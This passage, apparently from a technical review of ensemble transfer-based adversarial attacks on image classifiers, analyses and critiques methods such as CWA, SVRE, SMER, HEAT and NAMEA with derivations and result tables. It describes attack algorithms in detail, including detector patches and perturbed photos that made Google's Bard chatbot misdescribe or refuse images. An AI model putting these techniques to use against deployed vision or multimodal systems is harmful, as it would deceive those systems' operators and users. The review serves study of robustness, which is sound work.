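$$-\beta(a+b) + \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\,(H_B\, a + H_A\, b) = -\beta(a+b) + \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla_x (a \cdot b).$$

So the loop lowers both losses and also moves the image towards places where the two gradients agree more. Averaging A and B at a single point gives only the first term. With the scaling, the extra term is approximately the gradient of the two gradients' cosine similarity instead of their dot product. The derivation drops some terms involving each gradient's own direction and assumes that $\beta$ is close to zero.

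The bound supports the algorithm less well than this suggests. It holds only where the gradients sum to zero, and there they can't all point the same way. For example, six gradients of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine of −0.2. Raising the sum of dot products at such a point means shrinking the gradients towards zero rather than aligning them. If the gradients did point the same way, the right-hand side would be negative, which is impossible for an upper bound on a squared distance.

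The two goals also conflict. $M$ contains the inverse of the Hessian, so it grows as the surface gets flatter. In one dimension, with gradient $g$ and curvature $h$, the distance to the optimum is $g/h$ and the loss differs from its optimal value by $g^2/(2h)$. For a fixed gradient, a flatter surface therefore increases both the distance and the loss gap, so flatness helps only if the distance does not grow as the surface flattens.

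### The combined attack

CWA replaces the forward step of SAM with the CSE loop. The version with momentum, MI-CWA, does the following in each iteration:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss on the averaged logits and moves the image backwards by $r$ per pixel value.
2. It steps through the surrogates one at a time, adding each scaled gradient to an inner momentum and moving the image by $\beta$ times that sum.
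3. It takes the difference between the image after the last surrogate and the image at the start of the iteration, and adds it to an outer momentum.
4. It returns to the starting image and moves it by $\alpha$ along the sign of the outer momentum.

With $K$ surrogates, the backward step takes $K$ gradients and the loop takes another $K$, so an iteration needs twice as many gradients as in MI-FGSM. Chen and colleagues timed the attack at 1.8 seconds, against 0.8 for MI-FGSM and 3.0 for SVRE. The backward step can run on all surrogates in parallel, but the loop can't, because each surrogate needs the image updated in the previous surrogate's step.

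Chen and colleagues set $r$ to about 1.07 on the 0–255 scale, $\alpha$ to 3.2 and $\beta$ to 50. Their theory relies on an expansion for small $\beta$, which can't describe inner steps with a Euclidean length of 50, since Yang and colleagues found that an ensemble's gradient changes almost completely even over a step of 1.6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the cap of 16/255 implies, the cap allows a Euclidean change of at most about 24 on a 224 by 224 colour image. Each inner step is about twice that long, so clipping has to bring the image back. In Chen and colleagues' tests, success rose with $\beta$ and then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to a trade-off between a stronger push towards agreement and a larger approximation error.

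Removing the expansion leaves an inner loop much like SVRE's, except that it has no correction term and every surrogate has equal influence on the image.

### Results on 31 victims

The main experiment used 1,000 images, a cap of 16 and ten iterations. Four of the six surrogates were ordinarily trained ResNets. The other two, a ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer XCiT-S12, were adversarially trained. The victims were 16 ordinary networks, eight adversarially trained ones and seven other defences, such as compressing the image or cleaning it with a generative model. All the competing attacks averaged logits.

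The table gives success rates in percent, averaged from the published results for each victim. SSA computes gradients on copies of the image randomly altered in the frequency domain. RAP searches for flat regions with a long inner optimisation. MI-SAM and MI-CSE each use one half of CWA.

| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Other defences | Gradients, relative to MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
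| MI-FGSM | 82.1 | 37.2 | 87.2 | 1 |
| SVRE | 88.6 | 43.4 | 94.6 | 3 |
| Variance tuning | 90.9 | 48.3 | 95.3 | 20 |
| SSA | 93.5 | 38.1 | 96.5 | 20 |
| RAP | 85.8 | 51.1 | 82.3 | 340 |
| MI-SAM | 88.2 | 43.4 | 93.8 | 2 |
| MI-CSE | 96.1 | 74.7 | 96.6 | 1 |
| MI-CWA | 96.1 | 75.1 | 96.5 | 2 |
| SSA with CWA | 97.2 | 70.2 | 97.4 | 21 |

Against adversarially trained victims, MI-CWA succeeds twice as often as averaging logits and leads every earlier attack by at least 24 points. It also leads on the ordinary networks, though SSA is within 3 points. The column for other defences is less informative because six of those seven defences protect a ResNet-50, an architecture that is also among the surrogates. MI-FGSM already fools four of them on more than 95% of images.

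The settings may favour CWA somewhat. The count of 3 for SVRE implies one inner step per surrogate, whereas its inventors used four, so the baseline was probably weaker than it could have been. CWA's step of 3.2 is twice the usual 1.6. In Chen and colleagues' ablation, CWA's success dropped sharply once the step fell below about 2.55, so it would do badly at the standard setting. They also report that five iterations of CWA beat up to 50 iterations of the attacks they compared it with.

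### Which half does the work

MI-CSE and MI-CWA have almost the same success rates. Adding the backward step to the loop gains only 0.05 points on ordinary networks and 0.4 on adversarially trained ones, and doubles the computation. The backward step helps much more without the loop, where MI-SAM gains 6 points over MI-FGSM on both groups.

In other settings the backward step did harm. Chen and colleagues repeated the main experiment with the cap lowered to 4. MI-CWA then did worse than MI-CSE on every one of the 16 ordinary networks, by 2.6 points on average. If they kept the size of the backward step unchanged, as their description suggests, it took up a much larger share of the smaller cap. They also removed the outer momentum:

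| Attack without outer momentum | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 69.8 | 29.8 |
| SAM | 84.1 | 36.5 |
| CSE | 89.7 | 73.6 |
| CWA | 85.2 | 76.5 |

Here the backward step loses 4.6 points on ordinary victims and gains 2.9 on adversarially trained ones. Chen and colleagues write that the combination improves on its parts, but their results support this only for some victims and settings.

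### Where the large gains come from

The appendix repeats the experiment with two other sets of surrogates. The first is the main set without its two adversarially trained networks, which leaves the four ordinary ResNets. The second contains the four networks that Dong and colleagues used, three from the Inception line and a ResNet-152. The table compares all three sets on two groups of victims, the three ordinary transformers and the eight adversarially trained networks.

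| Attack | Transformers, main set | Transformers, four ResNets | Transformers, Dong's set | Adv. trained, main set | Adv. trained, four ResNets | Adv. trained, Dong's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 63.8 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| SVRE | 70.1 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 43.4 | 37.0 | 37.3 |
| MI-SAM | 73.2 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 43.4 | 36.6 | 36.9 |
| MI-CSE | 88.0 | 55.0 | 59.2 | 74.7 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
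| MI-CWA | 87.7 | 53.1 | 57.9 | 75.1 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

Without the two adversarially trained surrogates, CWA's lead over averaged logits on adversarially trained victims shrinks from 38 points to 2, and SVRE matches it. With four ResNets as surrogates, CWA does worse than plain averaging on transformers but keeps its lead on convolutional victims, for example 97.9% to 87.7% on EfficientNet-B0. MI-SAM, which never treats the surrogates separately, has the most stable gain of the three new attacks, at 8 to 9 points on transformers with every surrogate set.

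Adding the two adversarially trained surrogates raises MI-FGSM's success on similar victims only from 34.8% to 37.2%, but it raises MI-CSE's from 36.8% to 74.7%. Chen and colleagues explain that when surrogates are averaged, the others outweigh the one that resembles the victim, whereas their attack finds a weakness that all of them share.

Scaling the gradients explains this more simply. Adversarial training makes a network's output change little when the image changes slightly, so its gradient is usually short. When logits are averaged, that gradient stays short relative to those of the four ordinary ResNets, and the sign of the sum mostly follows the ResNets. CSE scales every gradient to the same length, so the two robust networks together get a third of the total influence. Like Zhang and colleagues in their test of the serial attack, Chen and colleagues didn't try averaging the scaled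 gradients, so their results can't separate the effect of giving the networks equal influence from the effect of using their gradients in turn.

The pattern also agrees with *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained with the same strategy. Two of the eight adversarially trained victims are larger versions of the XCiT surrogate. MI-CWA raised attack success from 22.8% to 77.8% on one and from 19.8% to 71.7% on the other.

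### Detectors and a chatbot

Chen and colleagues also attacked object detectors with a patch, a small square that has to work on every picture it is placed in. They trained it on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 and measured mean average precision, a score for how well a detector finds and labels objects. Lower scores are better for the attacker. Over the six detectors not used in training, the average was 37.4 for a patch trained on the averaged losses and 12.4 for one trained with CWA. The averaged-loss patch looked much like the patch trained on YOLOv5 alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that averaging relied almost entirely on the more vulnerable detector, which again suggests an imbalance between surrogates.

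In a further test they altered 100 photographs to push the features of three image encoders away from their original values, and submitted them to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. At a cap of 16, SSA made Bard misdescribe 4 images, claim it couldn't see 16 and refuse to discuss 2. With CWA added, the counts were 12, 27 and 4. At a cap of 32, adding CWA raised the total of the three counts only from 57 to 70. The published table has no row for unaltered photographs, so it doesn't show how often Bard would have claimed it couldn't see an image without the attack.

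### Are the images flatter and closer to the optima?

To check the theory, Chen and colleagues took a finished adversarial image and continued the attack on each of several adversarially trained networks, with full access, to find that network's optimum. They then plotted the loss along the line from the image to each optimum. The curves were flatter and the optima closer together with MI-CWA than with MI-FGSM. The plots cover two ResNet-50s and two XCiTs. One of the ResNet-50s comes from the same published source as one of the surrogates, and all four networks belong to the group on which CWA had its greatest advantage. An image that already fools a network will naturally be nearer to that network's optimum, so the plots don't show whether closeness causes transfer or results from it.

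They also measured the average cosine between gradients:

| Pairs of networks | MI-FGSM | MI-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and surrogate | 0.185 | 0.193 |
| Surrogate and victim | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Victim and victim | 0.061 | 0.076 |

Agreement rises slightly in every row. The 0.185 looks high beside the cosines of about 0.02 that Liu and colleagues found, but it may include each surrogate's cosine of 1 with itself. With six networks, that would put the average cosine between different surrogates at 0.022, and at 0.032 for MI-CWA. The gradients remain almost perpendicular, so the encourager changes their agreement much less than it changes the success rate.

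Chen and colleagues say that flatness and closeness to the surrogates' optima both correlate strongly with transfer, but they compare only two attacks, too few to establish a correlation. The backward step designed to produce flatness also contributes little to their best results.

### Later work on flatness

The idea that flat regions help transfer also applies to a single surrogate. *LGV* (2022) explains it by a misalignment between the surrogate's loss surface and the victim's. If the victim's surface is shifted a little, an image on a wide peak is still near the top, while one on a narrow peak has fallen off. The paper also warns that not every kind of flatness helps, because a gradient attack can't make progress on the flattest surface, where the gradient has vanished.

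The strongest evidence that flatness correlates with transfer comes from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which compares nine attacks that each use a single surrogate. It measures flatness by how much the loss varies in a small region around the adversarial image and by how steep the loss is there. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the correlation with transfer was −1 for variation and −0.87 for steepness, so images in flatter regions transferred better. The ranking by variation apparently matched the ranking by transfer exactly. But several of the nine attacks were designed to find flat regions or to average gradients over nearby points, so they differ in more than the flatness of the result. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced one of them, lists the lack of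 a theory linking flatness to transfer as its main limitation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that minimising either of the usual measures of flatness can leave an attack on a small flat patch surrounded by steep slopes, where the adversarial example works only on the surrogate. These measures are zeroth-order flatness, the largest change in loss within a given radius, and first-order flatness, the largest gradient within that radius. A small gradient throughout a region keeps the loss nearly constant there, so the steep slopes must lie outside the radius or between the points that the attack samples. If so, the radius matters as much as the measure, and CWA's backward step, which changes each pixel value by about 1, explores only a small radius. Zhang, Wang and colleagues combine the two measures in one objective and report better transfer than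 six earlier attacks, again for untargeted attacks.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, put flatness into a bound together with the choice of surrogates. Let $R_T$ be the average loss over possible victims, where a high value means that the attack fails, and $R_S$ the average over the surrogates. With high probability,

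$$R_T(x^{*}) \le R_S(x^{*}) + \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \rho} R_S(x^{*}+\delta) - R_S(x^{*})\Big] + \frac{D}{c} + \text{other terms}.$$

The bracketed term is the sharpness around the image. $D$ measures how differently victims and surrogates respond to images that already work on the surrogates, and $c$ is a constant. Even if every surrogate's loss is perfectly flat around an image, the image can still fail on the victims if $D$ is large. Unlike the bound of Yao and colleagues, this one doesn't require surrogates and victims to come from the same population.

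The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With six surrogates and 95% confidence, the term for having sampled only a few networks adds at least 0.69 to a loss that runs from 0 to 1. The bound also assumes the surrogates are drawn at random, although attackers pick them by hand. It is still useful for identifying which quantities matter, and CWA's results fit it. The two adversarially trained surrogates made the set more like the adversarially trained victims, which lowers $D$, and doubled MI-CSE's success rate, while the sharpness step added less than half a point. Zheng and colleagues therefore choose surrogates with different vulnerabilities and compute a separate backward perturbation for each one, whereas CWA uses a single step for the whole ensemble.

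## Removing gradient conflicts, and the case for keeping them

Surrogates with different vulnerabilities also have gradients that are harder to combine. The difficulty grew when attackers began to mix convolutional networks and vision transformers in one ensemble. Tang and colleagues found that earlier ensemble attacks succeed far less often with such mixtures. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10. An attack that weighted two small transformer surrogates equally fooled three convolutional victims on 32.8% of images and three transformer victims on 43.7%. Adding two convolutional surrogates, ResNet-18 and Inception v3, lowered the rates to 17.4% and 10.0%.

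Gradient conflict is one possible cause, but imbalance is another. The reported group averages appear to cover four victims and two surrogates each. If so, they imply that the attack on all four surrogates fooled the two transformer surrogates on only about 23% of images and the two convolutional surrogates on about 61%. The convolutional gradients therefore seem to have dominated the average. An attack that corrects this imbalance will look as if it had resolved a conflict.

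### Looking at different parts of a picture

The usual explanation for the conflict is that the two kinds of network rely on different parts of an image. In the bird photograph that Zhang and colleagues mapped, most of the networks relied on the head, but ViT gave more weight to the background, and one convolutional network, MobileNet, also differed from the rest by giving more weight to the body.

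*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), which introduced the NAMEA attack, reports a larger test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which the region that ResNet-18 attends to was replaced with random noise. As the masked region grew, accuracy fell by up to 30% on convolutional networks but by less than 10% on transformers. The paper attributes this difference to the transformers attending to other regions. But transformers may instead cope better with missing patches anywhere in the image. Masking a random region of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

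### Projecting out the opposed part

Gradient alignment, from Zhang and colleagues, treats a conflict as a negative dot product. For each surrogate $k$ with gradient $g_k$, the attack computes the mean gradient of the other surrogates, $\bar g_{-k}$. If the two point in opposed directions, it removes the opposed component from $g_k$:

$$g_k' = g_k - \frac{g_k \cdot \bar g_{-k}}{\lVert \bar g_{-k} \rVert_2^2}\, \bar g_{-k} \qquad \text{if } g_k \cdot \bar g_{-k} < 0.$$

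The attack then adds up the gradients and steps along the sign of the sum.

Suppose two surrogates have gradients (4, 2) and (−3, 1) over two pixels. Their dot product is −10, so they conflict. Gradient alignment projects the first gradient to (4, 2) + (−3, 1) = (1, 3), which is perpendicular to the second surrogate's original gradient. It projects the second to (−3, 1) + ½ × (4, 2) = (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to the first surrogate's original gradient. The original gradients sum to (1, 3), so a plain attack raises both pixels. The projected gradients sum to (0, 5), so gradient alignment raises only the second pixel.

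Gradient alignment is a form of adaptive weighting, because the projection adds a multiple of the other surrogates' gradients to $g_k$ and the final direction is still a weighted sum of the original gradients. In the example, (0, 5) is 1.5 times the first gradient plus 2 times the second. With two surrogates, the shorter gradient always gets the larger weight. If the gradients are equally long, the weights are equal and the sign step is the same as without projection.

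The change in weights is usually small. For example, if four surrogates have nearly perpendicular gradients of equal length, and one has a cosine of −0.02 with the mean of the others, the projection raises the others' weights by about 1%.

The gains are also small. In the experiment with four convolutional surrogates, gradient alignment raised success with averaged logits from 82.3% to 83.6%, and added 1.9 and 1.3 points for the other two averaging methods. The paper's text reports an average gain of 1.2 points, but the figures in its table average 1.5. These gains are far smaller than the nine or ten points separating averaged logits from the other two methods. Against five defences, removing gradient alignment from a combined attack lowered success by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

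Zhang and colleagues also describe the test for a conflict inconsistently. Their text uses the cosine of the two gradients, while their algorithm uses the dot product of the gradients' signs and then projects the raw gradients. The two tests disagree for gradients (10, −1, −1) and (10, 1, 1), whose signs have a dot product of −1 even though the gradients point in almost the same direction. The projection would then remove nearly everything they share. The list of settings also includes a conflict threshold of 0.1. If this means that any cosine below 0.1 counts as a conflict, the attack would treat almost every pair of surrogates as conflicting and remove the small component they have in common.

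### Extracting a common direction

Ma and colleagues base their attack, HEAT, on an idea from domain generalisation, which trains a model on several sources of data so that it also works on a new source. They treat each surrogate as one source and the victim as the new one.

At each iteration HEAT stacks the surrogates' gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$ and applies singular value decomposition, $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. This finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in pixel space, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how much of the gradients lies along each. HEAT keeps the first $m$ directions, just enough to cover 70% of the sum of the singular values, and combines them:

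$$v_{\text{shared}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i v_i.$$

A sign step along this vector gives a trial image. HEAT recomputes all the surrogates' gradients at that image and sums them with two weights per surrogate. The "intra-domain" weight should favour surrogates whose steps also work on the others, much like AdaEA's score. The "inter-domain" weight depends on each surrogate's loss at the trial image and on how well its gradient agrees with the others.

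If all the gradients were nearly parallel, the first direction would be close to their average. With nearly perpendicular gradients the result is stranger. Take two gradients $a$ and $b$ of length 1 with a cosine of $c$. The two directions are then $a+b$ and $a-b$, scaled to length 1, with singular values $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. Unless $c$ is above about 0.69, the 70% rule keeps both, and their weighted sum is

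$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2} = \sqrt 2\, a.$$

The "shared" direction is just the gradient of one surrogate. Which one depends on the signs of $v_1$ and $v_2$, which the decomposition doesn't determine. If both signs are reversed, the result is $-\sqrt 2\, a$, a step that lowers the loss. Ma and colleagues don't explain how they choose the signs.

The printed formulas for the weights have similar problems. To compute a surrogate's intra-domain weight, the formula takes the logarithm of the loss that its step causes on each other surrogate, divides it by the loss from that other surrogate's own step, and adds up the results. The logarithm is negative whenever the loss is below 1, which is the case while a network gives the true label a probability above 37%. If all the sums are negative, dividing by their total reverses the ranking, and the surrogate whose steps transfer worst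 gets the most weight. Ma and colleagues write that better-aligned surrogates get a larger alignment factor in the inter-domain weight, but the printed factor is 1 divided by the mean cosine, which is smaller for those surrogates. The code behind the results may differ from the formulas.

The experiments used the same four surrogates as AdaEA's main test, with I-FGSM, a perturbation cap of 8 and ten steps of size 0.8. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged from the individual results for four convolutional and four transformer victims.

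| Images | Convolutional: equal weights | AdaEA | HEAT | Transformers: equal weights | AdaEA | HEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 34.6 | 35.3 | 9.5 | 30.0 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 58.2 | 45.9 | 58.4 | 65.1 |
| ImageNet | 24.2 | 42.8 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 33.8 | 40.7 |

HEAT gained most on transformers, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than equal weights on convolutional victims. The equal-weights baseline on ImageNet is also weak. In AdaEA's own test, which used more and larger steps, equal weights succeeded more than twice as often as in HEAT's, and AdaEA beat them by only a few points. Part of HEAT's 23 to 28 point lead over equal weights on ImageNet may come from a setting where a plain attack makes little progress. With MI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, HEAT averaged 63.1%, against 60.5% for SVRE.

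In the CIFAR-10 ablation, the equal-weight attack averaged 13.0% over the eight victims. Adding the shared direction raised this to 31.7%, then adding the intra-domain weights raised it to 36.7%, and the full method reached 40.3%. The shared direction accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Ma and colleagues didn't test the weights without the shared direction. They also didn't compare against a plain average of gradients scaled to the same length, a control missing from the CWA experiments too.

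HEAT also didn't make the mixed ensemble clearly better than the transformers alone. With only ViT-T and DeiT-T as surrogates, it fooled convolutional victims on 33.7% of images and transformers on 58.2%. Adding the two convolutional networks raised the first rate to 35.8% but lowered the second to 47.0%. The equal-weight attack on the two transformers reached 32.8% and 43.7%.

### The regions a network ignores

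NAMEA adds the gradients from the regions each surrogate relies on to those from the regions it ignores, instead of identifying what the gradients have in common.

NAMEA finds the regions with Grad-CAM, which scores each part of an image by how much it supports the true label. Grad-CAM computes the score from a late layer of the network and the gradient of the label's logit with respect to that layer. Pixels that score at least 0.6 count as attended.

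Each of the ten outer iterations then has three stages:

1. Starting from the current image, the attack takes 16 sign steps, each on one randomly chosen surrogate, and visits every surrogate equally often.
2. It starts again from the same image and takes another 16 steps on the same sequence of surrogates. Before each gradient, it fills the region that the surrogate attended to in the first stage with random noise, so the surrogate has to rely on the rest of the picture.
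3. It removes the attended region from the second stage's final gradient, adds the result to the first stage's final gradient, and moves the real image by one sign step.

The first stage uses the whole image, although the paper presents it as an update on the attended areas. It closely resembles SMER's inner loop without the learned weights. In the printed version for I-FGSM, the merged gradient also comes from a single surrogate, the last one drawn. Both kinds of network influence this gradient mainly through the inner loops' earlier updates to the image.

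The main test used the same four surrogates and cap of 8, with 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and five runs. The victims were nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. The table gives average success rates in percent. DI-MI-FGSM is MI-FGSM combined with DIM.

| Base attack | Victims | Equal weights | AdaEA | SMER | NAMEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Transformers | 20.3 | 30.8 | 32.6 | 46.7 |
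| I-FGSM | Convolutional | 27.6 | 41.6 | 38.7 | 51.0 |
| MI-FGSM | Transformers | 39.3 | 44.3 | 48.4 | 58.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Convolutional | 46.3 | 50.9 | 54.3 | 63.2 |
| DI-MI-FGSM | Transformers | 50.0 | 54.8 | 72.1 | 77.5 |
| DI-MI-FGSM | Convolutional | 63.5 | 63.9 | 78.5 | 83.7 |

The abstract of *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* gives average gains of 15.0% over AdaEA and 9.6% over SMER. These are percentage points, since the gains in the table's six rows average 15.8 and 9.4 points, while the relative gains would be about 33% and 17%. The small differences from the abstract may come from a different averaging method. The paper also gives AdaEA an average of 47.6% on convolutional victims with MI-FGSM, which is wrong because the eight individual results average 50.9%.

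NAMEA's lead over SMER shrinks as the base attack gets stronger, from about 13 points with I-FGSM to about 5 with DI-MI-FGSM. With DI-MI-FGSM against nine defences that alter or clean the input, NAMEA averaged 63.3% and SMER 56.8%. AdaEA averaged 40.6%, slightly less than equal weights at 42.4%. NAMEA also beat SMER by 3 to 5 points on the commercial services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu, but the tests used 100 images each, so that lead is within sampling error.

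An appendix reports even larger leads with another base attack, DI-TIM-FGSM, but some of those numbers can't be right. For five of the six rival attacks, every result on convolutional victims is identical to the result with a different base attack, TIM, so the rows were probably copied by mistake.

NAMEA took 0.91 seconds per image, compared with 0.70 for SMER, 0.10 for AdaEA and 0.03 for equal weights. It computes 32 gradients per outer iteration, compared with 16 for SMER, and also needs the attention maps. Removing the second stage, which leaves something close to a plain inner loop, lowered average success by 9.2 points, and removing the first stage lowered it by 7.4. A separate step that rescales gradients inside each network added only 2 points.

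The improvement doesn't seem to come only from using more gradients. NAMEA still did better than SMER in a control test where SMER also received two randomly cut, shuffled and rotated copies of the image in each inner step. Masked images that kept the ignored regions also worked better than those that kept only the attended region or only random patches. These results suggest that the ignored regions matter.

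The evidence that this works by matching convolutional networks with transformers is weaker. The average success rate barely changed whether the second stage used the same surrogate as the first, another of the same kind, or one of the other kind. The paper attributes this to the random choice of surrogates, which lets every variant explore all the ignored regions. Another possibility is that forcing any network to use less obvious evidence gives gradients that transfer better, whatever regions the other surrogates rely on.

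### Why disagreement might help

In the theory of Yao and colleagues, as in the reasoning behind SMER, disagreement can help an attack. For the squared-error loss, the transferability error of the attacker's image $x^{*}$, measured against the best image within the cap, $x^{\text{best}}$, splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{TE}(x^{*}) = L_P(x^{\text{best}}) - \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x^{*}) - y\big)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(f(\theta; x^{*})\big)}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

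Here $f(\theta; x)$ is the output of a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\bar f(x)$ is the average output over all classifiers that training might have produced. The first term is fixed, so the error shrinks if either of the others grows. They measure diversity, which they also call prediction variance, by computing the variance of several classifiers' outputs on each adversarial image and averaging it over the images. With more than two classes, they use the logit of the correct label as the output. They recommend choosing surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

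But a larger expected loss doesn't always mean that more classifiers are fooled. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1, the true label is 1, and two classifiers both output −1. The vulnerability is 4, the variance is 0, and both classifiers are fooled. If the outputs are −3 and 1 instead, the average is still −1 and the vulnerability is still 4, but the variance rises to 4, so the expected loss doubles to 8. The second classifier now outputs the true label, so the success rate has halved. This happens because the squared error, like the cross-entropy, keeps growing as a wrong classifier becomes more wrong.

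The effect reverses when the average classifier is still right. If both classifiers output 0.5, neither is fooled. If they output −0.5 and 1.5, the average is the same but one is fooled. Variance can therefore raise the success rate when the attack is too weak to fool the average classifier, as is common for targeted attacks and robust victims. Once the average classifier is wrong, variance can lower the success rate.

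The variance in the formula is among possible victims, which an attacker doesn't choose, so diverse surrogates help only if they represent those victims better than similar surrogates would.

The second part of the theory bounds the error using a measure of complexity. For $K$ surrogates and a loss $\ell$,

$$\mathcal R_K = \mathbb E_{s}\Big[\sup_{x,y}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\, \ell\big(f(\theta_k; x), y\big)\Big],$$

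where each $s_k$ is randomly 1 or −1. The random signs split the surrogates into two groups, and the supremum looks for an input with a high loss on one group and a low loss on the other. If such an input exists for every split, an attacker can easily find images that fool the surrogates for reasons that apply to no other network. With four surrogates and a loss between 0 and $\beta$, this extreme case gives $\mathcal R_K = 0.5\beta$. If all four are copies of one network, it is at most about $0.19\beta$.

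With high probability,

$$\mathrm{TE}(x^{*}) \le 4\,\mathcal R_K + \text{a term for dependence between the surrogates}.$$

The second term contains a Hellinger integral, which compares the joint distribution of the surrogates with the one independent training would produce. For fully connected networks, the bound Yao and colleagues prove on $\mathcal R_K$ is the term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, and it grows with the networks' depth and the size of their weights. They conclude that attackers should use more surrogates, make them more diverse, and use simpler ones if the attack overfits.

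Diversity affects the two terms in opposite ways. Training surrogates independently keeps the dependence term small, but surrogates with completely unrelated weaknesses can make $\mathcal R_K$ large, because an image can then fool any subset of them without fooling the rest. The bound is therefore smaller for surrogates that are independent but still share some vulnerabilities.

Yao and colleagues report that experiments with 54 models support the theory. Such experiments can show whether variance, complexity and transfer move together as predicted, but they can't remove the trade-off between vulnerability and diversity. Yao and colleagues compare it to the bias-variance trade-off in ordinary machine learning.

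### Two kinds of disagreement

Methods such as gradient alignment and SVRE try to reduce disagreement between surrogates, while Yao and colleagues want more of it, but they mean different things by disagreement. Conflict methods measure how much the surrogates' gradients, which are directions in pixel space, differ at the current image. Prediction variance compares the classifiers' outputs at the finished image, each a single number.

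Classifiers can have similar predictions but very different gradients, or the reverse. On an unaltered photograph, several good networks may all give the true label a probability of 99%, yet their gradients are almost perpendicular. Two linear classifiers with the same weights and different constants have identical gradients everywhere but different outputs on every image.

Yao and colleagues see no contradiction either. They classify Xiong and colleagues' variance reduction as increasing vulnerability, because it improves the attack on a given set of surrogates, and ghost networks as increasing diversity.

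Variance and vulnerability affect each other during an attack. Suppose four linear classifiers have perpendicular gradients of length 1, and each outputs 1 for an image whose true label is 1. A step of length $s$ along one classifier's gradient lowers that classifier's output to $1-s$ and leaves the others unchanged. A step of the same length along the average gradient lowers all four outputs to $1-s/2$. The mean squared error is $s^2/4$ in both cases, but the first step produces variance and the second produces vulnerability. With $s = 1.5$, the first step fools one classifier and the second fools none. With $s = 3$, the first still fools only one, but the second fools all four. For an attack strong enough to fool every surrogate, resolving the disagreement is the better choice.

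SVRE reduces the differences between the surrogates' gradients, while SMER keeps them. SMER's better results favour keeping them, but SMER also gives every surrogate equal influence, which could account for some of its lead.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, take a middle position. They design camouflage textures that hide an object from object detectors, and argue that surrogates add little variety if their gradients are very similar and pull the texture in incompatible directions if their gradients are very different. They compare the gradients of candidate detectors before choosing an ensemble, then project and realign the gradients that still conflict. They report that SMER and NAMEA often do worse on three-dimensional objects than on ordinary images. A texture gives the attacker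 fewer values to change than an image does, which leaves less room to fool each surrogate separately, so conflicts that do little harm when attacking images could do more when optimizing textures.

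## What shared benchmarks show about each choice

The gains in the earlier sections mostly come from papers that introduced the winning method, and each paper chose its own surrogates, victims and settings. Two benchmarks offer a check on those gains. Zheng and colleagues tested five ways of combining surrogates in BlackboxBench, which first appeared in 2023, and Wang and colleagues ran eight ensemble attacks under one protocol in their 2026 review.

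### Eight ensemble attacks, one protocol

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from the 2017 competition, with the usual perturbation cap of 16, ten iterations and a step size of 1.6. Their surrogates were ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3, all normally trained convolutional networks. They tested the attacks on four unseen transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. The defences were an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing, which classifies by a vote over noisy copies of the image, and HGD, NRP and DiffPure, which clean the image before it is classified.

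The table gives untargeted success rates in percent, averaged over the published results for individual victims. The margin over plain averaging is in brackets. The last three attacks build their ensemble from variations on one network. LGV continues training a network at a high learning rate and collects copies along the way. MBA, the "more Bayesian attack", fine-tunes a network once to estimate a probability distribution over its weights, then samples networks from that distribution.

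| Attack | Four convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| AdaEA | 99.6 (−0.1) | 54.1 (−0.3) | 51.5 (+1.0) |
| SVRE | 99.6 (−0.1) | 54.2 (−0.2) | 49.2 (−1.2) |
| SMER | 96.0 (−3.7) | 55.3 (+0.9) | 48.7 (−1.7) |
| CWA | 96.8 (−2.9) | 39.7 (−14.7) | 46.0 (−4.4) |
| MBA | 98.9 (−0.8) | 71.0 (+16.6) | 56.6 (+6.2) |
| LGV | 91.3 (−8.4) | 44.6 (−9.8) | 44.1 (−6.3) |
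| Ghost networks | 74.7 (−25.0) | 24.7 (−29.7) | 34.5 (−16.0) |

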